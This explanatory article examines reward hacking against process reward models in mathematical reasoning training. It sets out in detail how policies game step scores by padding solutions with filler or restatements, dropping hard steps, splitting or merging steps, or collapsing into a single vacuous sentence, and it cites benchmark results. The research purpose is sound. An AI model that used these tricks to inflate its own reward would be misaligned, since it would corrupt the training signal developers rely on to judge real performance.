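# Overoptimization of process reward models in reasoning training

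## What is a process reward model, and how is it used in training?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, most often a solution to a mathematics problem. Developers of large language models use PRMs to pick the best of several generated solutions and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, generates attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

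A policy trained on step scores often learns to raise them without solving more problems, for instance by padding its solutions with easy steps. Researchers call this well-known problem reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers intended. Overoptimization is the wider term for training against an imperfect reward past the point where true performance stops improving or falls.

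### One problem, three rewards

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses a short algebra problem to show how people label steps. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that is equivalent to 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The answer is 14. The table compares a correct solution with one that fails to double the 7 at step 5. Its scores are illustrative.

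| Step | Correct solution | PRM | Faulty solution | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x. | 0.99 | Call the numerator x. | 0.99 |
| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7. | 0.98 | The denominator is 3x − 7. | 0.98 |
| 3 | So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | 0.97 | So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | 0.97 |
| 4 | So 5x = 2(3x − 7). | 0.97 | So 5x = 2(3x − 7). | 0.97 |
| 5 | So 5x = 6x − 14. | 0.96 | So 5x = 6x − 7. | 0.15 |
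| 6 | So x = 14. | 0.97 | So x = 7. | 0.10 |
| ORM, whole solution | | 0.93 | | 0.30 |
| Verified outcome reward | | 1 | | 0 |

The PRM reads the problem and the steps so far and returns a number after each step. An outcome reward model (ORM) is also a learned model, but it returns one number for the whole solution, an estimate of whether the answer is right. A verified outcome reward uses no learned model. A rule compares the final answer with the known one, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. The rule needs a known answer for every problem, while a PRM or an ORM can score a solution without one.

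To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores into one number, which is called aggregation. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, which gives about 0.85 for the correct solution above and 0.01 for the faulty one. The developer also has to define a step. Lightman and colleagues treat each line as a step, while other developers use tags or numbered labels. The policy generates these line breaks, tags or labels, so its output determines how many steps are scored.

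*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares a PRM with an outcome reward model (ORM) on a Hungarian school-leaving exam question about an arithmetic sequence whose 13th term is −18. The PRM selected a correct solution from 256 candidates and scored the steps shown in the paper between 0.85 and 0.99. The ORM gave that solution 0.73 and selected another with a score of 0.84. This second solution added the first six terms incorrectly and ended at −8. The PRM gave its incorrect sum 0.53 and its final line 0.38. In both solutions, the PRM gave 0.99 to the opening step, which only names the common difference d.

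### Where the step labels come from

To train a PRM, developers need many solutions with a label on every step. The PRM outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each step, and training pushes that number towards the label, typically 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. The labels come from human annotators, from sampling, or from another language model.

Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, the best-known human-labelled dataset, which contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-generated solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. They labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the dataset they stopped at the first negative step. The team mostly showed them wrong solutions that its current PRM rated highly, because those were the most useful for training it.

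A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but does not progress towards the solution. In an early phase, markers built solutions one step at a time, and many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded sensible but made almost no progress. When Lightman and colleagues later used the PRM to rank solutions, they counted neutral steps as positive because this worked slightly better (78.2% of problems solved, against 77.4% when neutral counted as negative). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

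Wang and colleagues labelled steps without human markers. Their method cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it N times from there, and counts how many of the endings reach the known answer. The step's soft label is the fraction that do. Its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 if none does. Suppose N is 8 and seven endings reach 14 after the correct line 5x = 2(3x − 7). The soft label is 0.875 and the hard label is 1. If the next line is the faulty 5x = 6x − 7, and the model corrects the error and reaches 14 in only one of the eight endings, the soft label drops to 0.125 but the hard label is still 1.

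For their own PRM, Wang and colleagues used hard labels with N = 8 on roughly 440,000 solutions. They also labeled 160 steps by hand to check the hard labels. When a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the endings, the hard labels matched the manual ones 86% of the time at N = 4 and less often at higher N, which they attributed to false positives. Sampling also measures something different from what a human labeler judges. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish labels for correctness from labels for value, meaning the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. They note that a logically correct step does not necessarily have a higher chance of leading to the right answer.

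When a language model acts as judge, it reads the solution and writes a verdict on each step. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) compared PRMs trained on a judge's labels with PRMs trained on labels obtained by sampling. The judge's labels took less time to produce and gave a PRM that was better at selecting solutions. These labels depend heavily on the judge's instructions. For example, the rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) has a middle grade, "OK", for steps that are correct but redundant, including encouragement such as "Good job!".

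### The training loop

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems repeats one cycle. The policy generates several solutions to a question, and a PRM, an ORM or a rule scores them. The training code turns the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a solution or step did than a baseline. An update then makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely, and the slightly changed policy generates the next batch.

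Most work on this subject uses one of two algorithms. One is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update by clipping. Clipping removes the incentive to move the probability of an output beyond a set distance from its old value (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). For its baseline, PPO trains a second network, the value model, which predicts how much reward is still to come at each point in the text and is typically about as large as the policy.

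Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps the clipping and drops the value model. It samples a group of solutions to the same question and takes their average reward as the baseline:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four solutions have verified rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per question than PPO, because the advantage depends entirely on how a solution compares with the others for the same question. When all the solutions are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, and as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the policy then learns nothing from the reward. Step scores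 are appealing in large part because they can differ even among solutions that all fail.

A PRM gives a reward at the end of each step instead of once at the end of the solution. *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO normalises the step scores across the group, then sets the advantage of each token (a word or piece of a word) to the sum of the normalised scores from that token's step to the end of the solution. This sum of the remaining rewards is called the return. The number of steps therefore directly affects the advantages used to train the policy.

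Both algorithms usually carry a penalty for drifting from the starting model. PPO commonly subtracts it from the reward at each token, and GRPO puts it in the training loss. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, write the pieces as one quantity, which training maximises on average over questions and solutions:

α × (sum of step scores) + Correct − β × log(π / π_ref)

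Correct is the verified outcome reward. π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the solution, and α and β are weights. Without the middle term, the PRM is the only source of reward. The drift penalty can slow reward hacking, but it penalizes changes of the same size equally, whether they improve the mathematics or exploit the scorer.

### The early results

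True performance in this field usually means accuracy, the share of test problems on which the model's final answer matches the known one. Two common tests are GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the harder MATH. Accuracy also counts correct answers reached by wrong reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) describe a problem about how many face masks someone uses in two days at 6 a day. The model writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and reaches the correct answer, 12.

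A DeepMind study made the first broad comparison of process and outcome feedback on a natural-language task. It used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model, and measured how often final answers were wrong and how often solutions with a right final answer contained a wrong step (trace error). A model trained on full worked solutions had a final-answer error of 22.3%, close to the 23.5% of a model trained only on whether its answers were right. Their trace errors differed more, at 11.4% and 19.8%, though disagreement among the human raters makes these two figures rough.

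Uesato and colleagues also trained a policy with a PRM, built from only 1,560 marked solutions. At each step the policy proposed 96 candidates, and the one the PRM scored highest became the next line. The policy was then trained to imitate the finished solutions. With the PRM also used to select among samples at test time, this gave 12.9% final-answer error and 3.8% trace error. With an ORM, the policy generated 96 complete solutions per problem and was trained to imitate the top-scoring one, which gave 12.7% and 3.4%. Training on whether the final answer was correct, with an ORM used for selection at test time, gave 14.2% and 3.7%. The differences between the three methods are small. The step-by-step method also left little room for padding. The PRM only compared candidates for the same next step, so a longer solution earned no extra reward, and generation stopped after 15 steps.

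The OpenAI study by Lightman and colleagues raised hopes for PRMs the most. They generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems with a model built on GPT-4 and used different scorers to choose one for each problem. In the conference version (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), the PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of problems, the ORM's on 72.4%, and the most common answer on 69.6%. The PRM's lead widened as the number of candidates grew. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 candidates each, the PRM reached 72.9% and the ORM 63.8%.

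The two reward models had learned from different data, so the team ran a smaller experiment that varied only the type of supervision, and step labels again gave better results. They argued that process supervision was also safer, because it directly rewards reasoning that humans endorse, so in this case the safer method also performed better. But they deliberately did not train the generator against the PRM, which they called a natural next step.

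Wang and colleagues used PPO with their PRM as the reward to train Mistral-7B, a small open model. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, while PPO with an ORM reached 81.8% and 31.3%. *DeepSeekMath* also reports that step rewards outperformed whole-solution rewards in training a 1.3-billion-parameter model with GRPO. In both comparisons, the alternative reward under the same algorithm was a learned ORM, so they don't show how a PRM would compare with a reward based on checking the final answer.

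### Choosing a solution and training on the score

When a PRM chooses among finished solutions, the generator doesn't change. An error in the PRM does damage only if a candidate happens to contain something the PRM overrates and outscores the rest because of it. A larger pool makes this more likely, and some scorers get worse with more candidates. Lightman and colleagues found that their ORM became less accurate on the easiest problems as the pool grew, while their PRM did not. In the *Math-Shepherd* experiments, 7-billion-parameter reward models lost accuracy with more candidates, while 70-billion-parameter ones gained accuracy.

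A fixed generator can't adapt to the PRM's errors, but a policy in training can. If the PRM scores some kind of step too highly, an update makes that kind of step more common, so the next batch contains more of it and the PRM overrates it again. A flaw too rare to appear in 1,860 samples can therefore become common in the policy's output. Training also involves scoring more solutions. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions with 64 solutions each, so one pass over them produces some 9.2 million scored solutions, all of which are used to update the policy.

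As training proceeds, the policy moves away from the kind of text the PRM learned to score. Wang and colleagues' results on MATH problems show a sign of this. Before PPO, using the PRM to choose among 256 solutions gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After PPO, the PRM gave 41.1% and majority voting 42.3%. They suggest that the original PRM was no longer good enough for the stronger policy. Training may also have already pulled the policy towards solutions the PRM rates highly, leaving smaller differences between their scores. This is not reward hacking, since accuracy rose, but the PRM lost its advantage over majority voting within a single run. To avoid this problem, *DeepSeekMath* retrains its reward model on fresh samples from the policy, with 10% older data mixed in.

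Later papers are more cautious about using PRMs in training. Liu and colleagues find that PRMs are often better than ORMs for selection but have a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns against naive reliance on PRMs as the main reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes the problem to the PRM being a learned verifier, which lets models game the scores for individual steps after rule-based checking had stopped them from gaming the scores for answers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute it mainly to a mismatch between the two uses, because developers typically choose among solutions by their lowest step score, while standard reinforcement learning adds the step scores up.

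## How does the way step scores are combined pay for extra or missing steps?

Under every rule for combining step scores into one number, a solution can get a higher score through changes that have nothing to do with whether the answer is right, such as adding an easy step or dropping a hard one.

The table compares three solutions to the same problem, using made-up scores. Solution A is wrong. Its five steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and the mistake is in the third. Solution B is right and has four steps that each score 0.9. Solution C is a single vacuous step, one that makes no checkable claim, such as "Let us think about this carefully". It scores 0.98, close to the score of the opening line in the *Math-Shepherd* example, which only named a variable. The table also shows A with ten filler steps added at the end. Each is an easy true line, such as a restated number, and scores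 0.95.

In the formulas, K is the number of steps and r₁ to r_K are their scores. For the rules that need each step marked correct or incorrect, a step counts as correct if its score is above 0.5.

| Rule | Formula | A (wrong) | A + 10 fillers | B (right) | C (vacuous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K | 3.6 | 13.1 | 3.6 | 0.98 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(K−1)r_K | 2.98 | 6.63 | 3.10 | 0.98 |
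| Mean | (r₁ + … + r_K) / K | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Geometric mean | (r₁ × … × r_K)^(1/K) | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Fraction marked correct | steps marked correct / K | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |
| Verdict divided by step count | c₁/K + … + c_K/K, each c being +1 or −1 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum | lowest of r₁ … r_K | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Product | r₁ × r₂ × … × r_K | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
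| Last step | r_K | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

### Sums

Adding a step with score x raises the sum by x. PRM scores are usually positive, so even a poor extra step usually raises the sum. In one training sample from Gao and colleagues, the PRM gave only 0.12 to a line reading "Step ready.", but the line still added 0.12 to the return. A and B both start at 3.6 because A's fifth step makes up for its mistake. Ten filler steps then raise A's sum to 13.1, and the sum has no upper limit.

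Discounting multiplies each later reward by another factor of γ, a number just below 1. With γ = 0.9, the first filler step after A's five steps adds 0.56 to the return, and the tenth adds 0.22. Endless padding could add no more than 5.6 in total, but that is more than B's whole return of 3.10. Discounting therefore limits the total gain from padding, but each filler step still raises the return. In Cheng and colleagues' worked example, γ is 1, which gives the plain sum.

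Summing the scores also gives earlier steps credit for the padding, because a step's return includes the scores of all later steps. A's faulty third step has a return of 1.8 without the fillers and 11.3 with them, so the padding makes the mistake look valuable.

### Averages and fractions

An extra step raises the mean only if its score is above the current mean. A's mean is 0.72, so filler steps scored 0.95 raise it. With n fillers, the mean is (3.6 + 0.95n) / (5 + n), which exceeds B's 0.9 when n is greater than 18. With the geometric mean, it takes 33 fillers because low scores have more weight.

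Averaging also rewards cutting steps, because removing any step that scores below the mean raises the mean. A solution therefore gets its highest possible mean when only its best-scoring step is left. C is such a solution, and its mean of 0.98 beats B and any amount of padding with steps that score 0.95. Averaging blurs the difference between good and bad reasoning even when nobody is optimising against it. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports that the weakest language model in a benchmark comparison kept about 77% of the top model's score under a PRM's average, while a stricter measure of the reasoning structure showed a drop of about 52%. The paper attributes this to partial credit for valid steps inside flawed chains.

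The fraction of steps marked correct behaves like a mean of zeros and ones. Padding can't raise B's score, which is already 1, but ten filler steps raise A's from 4/5 to 14/15. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward of this kind in training, with 40% of the weight on the fraction and 60% on the PRM's overall verdict on the solution. If the verdict on A is "wrong", the ten fillers raise its reward from 0.32 to 0.37. This gain is small, but GRPO compares solutions within a group and can act on small differences. The policy in this experiment learned to write more steps.

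*Grounding the Score* (2026) lists a related ranking rule that divides the position of the first wrong step by the number of steps. Padding can raise or lower this score, depending on where it is added. Ten filler steps before A's mistake raise the score from 3/5 to 13/15, but adding them at the end instead lowers it to 3/15.

Two methods divide step scores by the number of steps, K. Gao and colleagues divide each PRM score by K, so the total is the mean score. Rahman and colleagues divide each step's verdict of +1 or −1 by K. Any solution with no step marked wrong then totals 1, regardless of its length, so by itself this rule is neutral between B and C. Subtracting a baseline from each step removes that neutrality.

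### Minimum, product and last step

Neither the minimum nor the product rewards padding. An added step can't raise the minimum, and one that scores below 0.2 would lower A's. Each filler step multiplies the product by 0.95, so ten of them lower A's from 0.10 to 0.06. But both rules reward leaving steps out. Without its third step, A's minimum rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and its product from 0.10 to 0.52. Dropping one of B's correct steps also raises its product, from 0.66 to 0.73, although the argument may need that step.

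This arithmetic assumes that the remaining scores stay the same, but a PRM's score for a step depends on the earlier steps, so a gap may change it. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested this with seven scoring models and two sets of mathematics problems, using 32 candidate solutions per problem. The test deleted one step from a solution, rescored the shortened version, and put it into the pool in place of another candidate. Selecting by the product changed the chosen solution more often than selecting by the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of model and problem set, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The difference was similar against the minimum (10.1 points) and larger against the last step (12.7). When the replaced candidate had not been the first choice under either the product or the geometric mean, every change of choice was to the shortened solution.

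The effect was much smaller for the Qwen PRM in the study, with 12 changes under the product and 7 under the geometric mean on 397 grade-school problems. A better scorer evidently offsets part of the incentive. But the study didn't train a model against such a scorer, and Zheng's edits were not chosen to exploit it.

The last-step rule is the easiest to exploit, because one filler step at the end raises A's score from 0.80 to 0.95, above B's. Further filler steps don't raise it any more.

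Sums therefore reward adding steps, products and minimums reward leaving them out, and a mean can reward either, depending on the solution's existing scores. None of these rules removes the incentive to exploit the scoring as long as harmless text scores high. For example, C beats B under the mean, the minimum and the product. It loses under the sum, 0.98 to 3.6, but four copies of its sentence would score 3.92.

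### How baselines add a charge for each step

Subtracting the baseline once from a solution's total reward affects long and short solutions equally, whereas subtracting it from each step's reward before summing means it is subtracted more times from solutions with more steps.

The step-scored version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* takes it off every step, because it normalises the step scores before adding them up. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which only changes the scale, the advantage at a solution's first step is

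K × (the solution's own mean − the group's mean)

Suppose the group consists of B and C. Their five steps average 0.916. B's first step gets 4 × (0.9 − 0.916) = −0.064, and C gets 0.98 − 0.916 = +0.064. The update therefore makes B, the correct solution, less likely and C, the vacuous sentence, more likely, even though B's step scores sum to 3.6 and C's to 0.98. If the baseline were the average of these two totals, 2.29, B would get +1.31 and C −1.31.

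This scheme can still reward padding if the padding scores above the group's average. In a group of B and the padded A, the average is about 0.879. A's first step has a slightly negative advantage, −0.08, so the solution as a whole counts as worse than B. But the first filler has an advantage of +0.71, because all ten fillers score above average. Training therefore makes the filler more likely even though it appears in the worse solution. The fillers also shrink the penalty on A's mistake to −0.13, from −0.6 in a group of B and the unpadded A.

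This problem was known in reinforcement learning well before PRMs. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied agents that learn from a reward model trained to recognise expert behaviour. If every step's reward is positive, an agent can gain by going in circles. In the paper's small example, an expert reaches the goal in two moves. With the paper's reward values and a discount of 0.99, the expert's path earns about 0.77, while a path that goes back and repeats the first move earns about 1.06. If every reward is negative, the agent gains by ending early.

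*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured both effects in simple simulated tasks. With positive rewards, agents always ran to the time limit and failed to learn. Negative rewards worked well when finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could end in other ways, negative rewards led to shorter episodes and a lower success rate. Text generation resembles this second case, because a language model can stop writing at any point without having solved the problem. Subtracting a per-step average makes some step rewards negative, which gives the model an incentive to stop before those steps.

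Cheng and colleagues ran into this penalty on extra steps after they had replaced the sum with a version of the minimum. Their method reweights the step scores so that they add up to roughly the lowest one, so most steps contribute almost nothing. They first tried subtracting a step-level baseline at each step, equal to the average reward per step in the other solutions to the same question. Suppose the other solutions are all like B, with a total of 0.9 over four steps, or 0.225 per step. A new four-step solution with the same total gets 0.9 − 4 × 0.225 = 0. It would get −0.9 if written as eight steps and +0.675 if written as one. The policy eventually wrote everything as one very long step. They fixed this by subtracting a single average from the return at each token, without accumulating it over the steps, and by computing that average over the maximum generation length so that response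 lengths don't affect it.

Dividing each step's verdict by the step count K, which was neutral between B and C, fails in the same way once the group average is subtracted. Rahman and colleagues subtract μ, the average over all steps in the group, from each step's divided verdict. If every step in a solution is marked correct, its step rewards then add up to 1 − Kμ, so when μ is positive, the best K is 1. In a group of A, B and C, μ is 0.26, so B totals −0.04 and C totals +0.74. Rahman and colleagues attribute the collapse into one step to the undiluted reward of 1/1 that a single step earns. That reward gives the whole solution an advantage only because of the subtraction, since without it four steps at 1/4 would earn just as much.

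Developers can also subtract a fixed penalty c, set by hand, from each step's score. In the example, the fillers score 0.95 and B's honest steps score 0.9, so any c low enough to keep B's steps positive keeps the fillers positive too. A c of 0.95 gives B a total of −0.2 and C a total of +0.03. Gao and colleagues tested a length penalty and division by K on a finished solution to a word problem about baseball cards, which they padded in several ways. Under the penalty, adding empty lines such as "Step done." or repeating a middle step still gave a much higher return than the original. When they repeated the final sentence often enough, the padded text had a higher return than the original under both methods.

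### Why a good ranking rule can be a bad reward

Developers mostly chose aggregation rules by how well they rank finished solutions. Ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the incentives to add or omit steps, because rules with quite different incentives can have almost the same accuracy. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean and the minimum both ranked well, the mean slightly better, but adopted the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. In Zheng's unedited pools, the Qwen PRM picked a correct answer on 447 of 500 grade-school problems with either the product or the geometric mean. On 500 harder problems, it picked a correct answer on 372 with the product and 369 with the geometric mean. Yet the two rules picked different solutions on 121 of the grade-school problems and 216 of the harder ones.

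When the rules differ in how well they rank solutions, the reason is unrelated to exploitation. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains that the product and the minimum make sense when each score is the probability that the step is correct. A PRM trained on sampled endings instead estimates the chance of eventual success. Those estimates overlap from step to step, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. If the chance stays at 0.9 throughout a 14-step solution, the product is 0.23. The last score ranked solutions much better than the product or the minimum for PRMs of this kind, but worse than either for PRMs trained on human or model judgements. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found a similar split for the last score. A developer who therefore used the last score to train against a PRM built from sampled endings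 would be adopting a rule that a single closing line can exploit.

C's win also matters little in ranking, because an unoptimised generator rarely answers a mathematics problem with one empty sentence, but a policy can learn to do this during training.

Search can exploit a PRM through both extra and missing steps under the same scoring rule, even when the language model stays fixed. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) used the last-step rule and compared choosing among complete solutions with beam search, which extends only the partial solutions the PRM scores highest. Beam search was clearly better with few samples, but often fell behind as the number of samples grew towards 256. On easy problems its accuracy fell with more search, while choosing among complete solutions showed no such decline. Some of the solutions that search found ended in repetitive steps with little information,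 and others were only one or two steps long.

Training also has to divide credit among the steps, and a developer who ranks solutions by the minimum step score will, by default, train on the sum. Cheng and colleagues blame this mismatch for reward hacking. They argue for using the minimum in training as well, because it stays within the range of a single score, while the sum's range grows with the number of steps. In a blog post on the same project, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) say they passed over the product because it goes towards zero in long solutions and can't handle negative scores, since two bad steps at −0.5 would multiply to +0.25. The mismatch explains the padding well, but it can't be the whole cause, because C also wins under the minimum.

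### The policy decides where a step begins

Because the policy writes the markers that separate steps, it can change K without adding or removing any mathematics.

If both halves keep the original score, splitting each of A's four good steps in two raises the mean from 0.72 to 0.78 and the fraction marked correct from 4/5 to 8/9, without adding any content. Splitting all of B's steps the same way doubles its sum to 7.2 and cuts its product from 0.66 to 0.43. Merging B into one step with a score of 0.9 raises the product to 0.9. Merging can also hide an error if the PRM scores the combined step higher than the 0.2 it gave the mistake alone. A limit on text length would not prevent any of this, because splitting and merging hardly change the number of words.

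The PRM and the training code may count steps differently. Rahman and colleagues first trained their policy on 113,000 worked examples to put each step between tags, and the reward formula counted those tags. When the policy later put a whole solution between one pair of tags, the PRM still treated it as several steps and usually marked the first one correct, while the formula divided by one because it counted only one tagged step.

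## Which kinds of step do process reward models score too highly?

Padding increases the reward only if the PRM scores it highly. PRMs give too high a score to restatements, announcements of a plan, repeated correct steps, fluent but false claims, connecting words such as "therefore", and solutions to a different question. A step's position in the solution also affects its score. Researchers usually find these weaknesses by editing a solution and scoring it again. The score should stay the same if the edit preserves the logic and fall if the edit breaks it.

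### Restatements, repeats and announcements

*PRMBench* (Song, Su et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to insert specific flaws into correct solutions from PRM800K. These included redundant steps, which could be deleted without harming the solution, and circular reasoning, which loops back to an earlier step. The benchmark's score combines performance on good and flawed steps, and random guessing scores 50. Fourteen open PRMs averaged 50.5 on redundancy and 52.9 on circular reasoning, while human annotators scored 80.2 and 81.7. Even Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong open model from Alibaba, scored only 49.0 on redundancy, although it scored 71.8 on steps that contradict established facts. Most PRMs learn to judge whether a step is correct, and redundant steps are correct, so giving them high scores is consistent with what the PRMs learned.

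In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) measured how far such text can raise a score. They generated 5,000 solutions to 1,000 problems with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, planted an error in half of them, and kept 4,687 after filtering. They then edited the solutions in three ways, none of which changed the final answer. They inserted restatements that open with phrases such as "To summarise the progress so far", reordered independent steps, or added confidence markers such as "clearly" or "by definition". The table shows the share of solutions whose mean step score rose by more than a tenth of its original value.

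| PRM | Restatements | Reordering | Confidence markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

In nearly half of the solutions, the Qwen PRM must have rated the restatements well above the average of the solution's own steps. These were probably the weaker solutions, because a mean above 0.91 cannot rise by 10% when the maximum score is 1. The table counts only increases, so it does not show that restatements lowered Math-Shepherd's overall average by 0.027 while raising the score of 22.4% of solutions. RLHFlow looks robust mainly because its scores hardly tracked correctness in the first place. Their correlation with correctness was 0.10, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 for the other four PRMs.

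The content of the padding matters too, because text has to resemble mathematical working to score well. Restatements reduced the correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and correctness by 0.128, but neutral filler reduced it by only 0.012. Similarly, the line "Step ready." in Gao and colleagues' training sample scored only 0.12.

Announcements can meet that condition without containing any mathematics, as in the opening line in *Math-Shepherd* that scored 0.99. A policy trained on the Qwen PRM's scores eventually wrote only a sentence announcing that it would solve the problem.

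### Fluent but false claims

PRMs also score wrong steps too highly. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that the Qwen PRM accepted 69.3% of the flawed steps on PRMBench and rejected only 4.3% of the good ones. Song and colleagues found the same bias in two other open PRMs, which recognised over 95% of good steps but only 21% and 13% of flawed ones. Not every PRM has this bias. GenPRM-7B, which writes out its verdicts, caught 74% of flawed steps but recognised only 52% of good ones.

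The 69.3% acceptance rate includes redundant and circular steps, which PRMBench counts as errors and which make up about 27% of its flawed steps, according to its statistics. Even if the Qwen PRM had accepted all of them, it would still have accepted more than half of the other flawed steps.

Confident wording seems to do little by itself. The open PRMs averaged 64.2 on false claims stated with great confidence and 61.5 on ordinary factual errors. In the *EST-PRM* test, confidence markers had the weakest effect on four of the five PRMs. Apart from redundancy and circularity, the open PRMs did worst on arguments that leave out a necessary condition, averaging 54.4 against 81.6 for human annotators. This weakness helps a policy that leaves out difficult steps.

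Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting wrong steps does more damage than rejecting right ones. Suppose a scorer gives each candidate solution a plain pass or fail, and a developer picks one of those that pass. If a share p of the candidates are right, and the scorer passes all of them along with a share α of the wrong ones, then with many candidates the chance of picking a right one approaches

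p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the ceiling is one in three, however many candidates the developer samples. A scorer that passes no wrong solutions but rejects some right ones has no such ceiling, because more sampling eventually produces a right solution that passes. The argument is weaker for training, where scoring a correct step too low can give it a negative advantage.

### Where a step stands

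Reordering independent steps does not change the mathematics, but it raised the scores of about 30% of solutions under Math-Shepherd and Skywork. For Math-Shepherd, the correlation between score and correctness fell from 0.38 to 0.23. Annotators checked a sample of the reordered solutions and judged the reasoning invalid in 11.3% of them, and the researchers removed the solutions that failed. Any invalid solutions that remained would not explain the increases, because invalid reasoning should lower a score.

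Whether a PRM catches an error can also depend on where the error occurs. Song and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd and another PRM, ReasonEval-7B, missed early errors more often than late ones, while general-purpose commercial models prompted to act as critics did about equally well on both. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by the team that built the Qwen PRM, reports that for four open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd and Skywork-7B, the final step got the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The team concludes that these PRMs had shifted towards judging the answer. If so, they check earlier steps less closely than one would expect from step-by-step scoring.

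### A solution to a different question

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest set of tests, from simple edits to a full training run. They tested the edits on the Qwen PRM and the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. They had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people marked the first error, and check the results. The reward for a solution was its lowest step score for Qwen and its last step score for Skywork, matching what each PRM was trained to predict. The table gives the average change in that reward.

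| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| *Logic unchanged* | | |
| Rephrase | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| *Logic broken or question altered* | | |
| Swap in another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the question's numbers | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

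Harmless rewording barely changed either PRM's scores, but broken logic lowered them unevenly. Skywork did not penalize most inserted assumptions. The Qwen PRM cut the reward to zero for many solutions with inserted assumptions, but barely lowered it for a substantial number of others.

The results for swapped questions are less clear. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that Skywork reliably penalises a solution to the wrong question, with a typical drop of about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly does not. Yet their averages show a larger drop for the Qwen PRM, so it is uncertain which PRM detects swaps better. The small average drops suggest that both often fail to detect them.

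The Qwen PRM's score also fell by only 0.07 when the question was removed, but by 0.85 when the question's numbers were changed to no longer match the solution. This suggests that the model penalizes contradictions but gives little weight to whether the solution answers the question. An earlier study, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), had swapped questions and changed numbers on a smaller Skywork PRM. It also tested cutting the question short, and its title states a similar conclusion.

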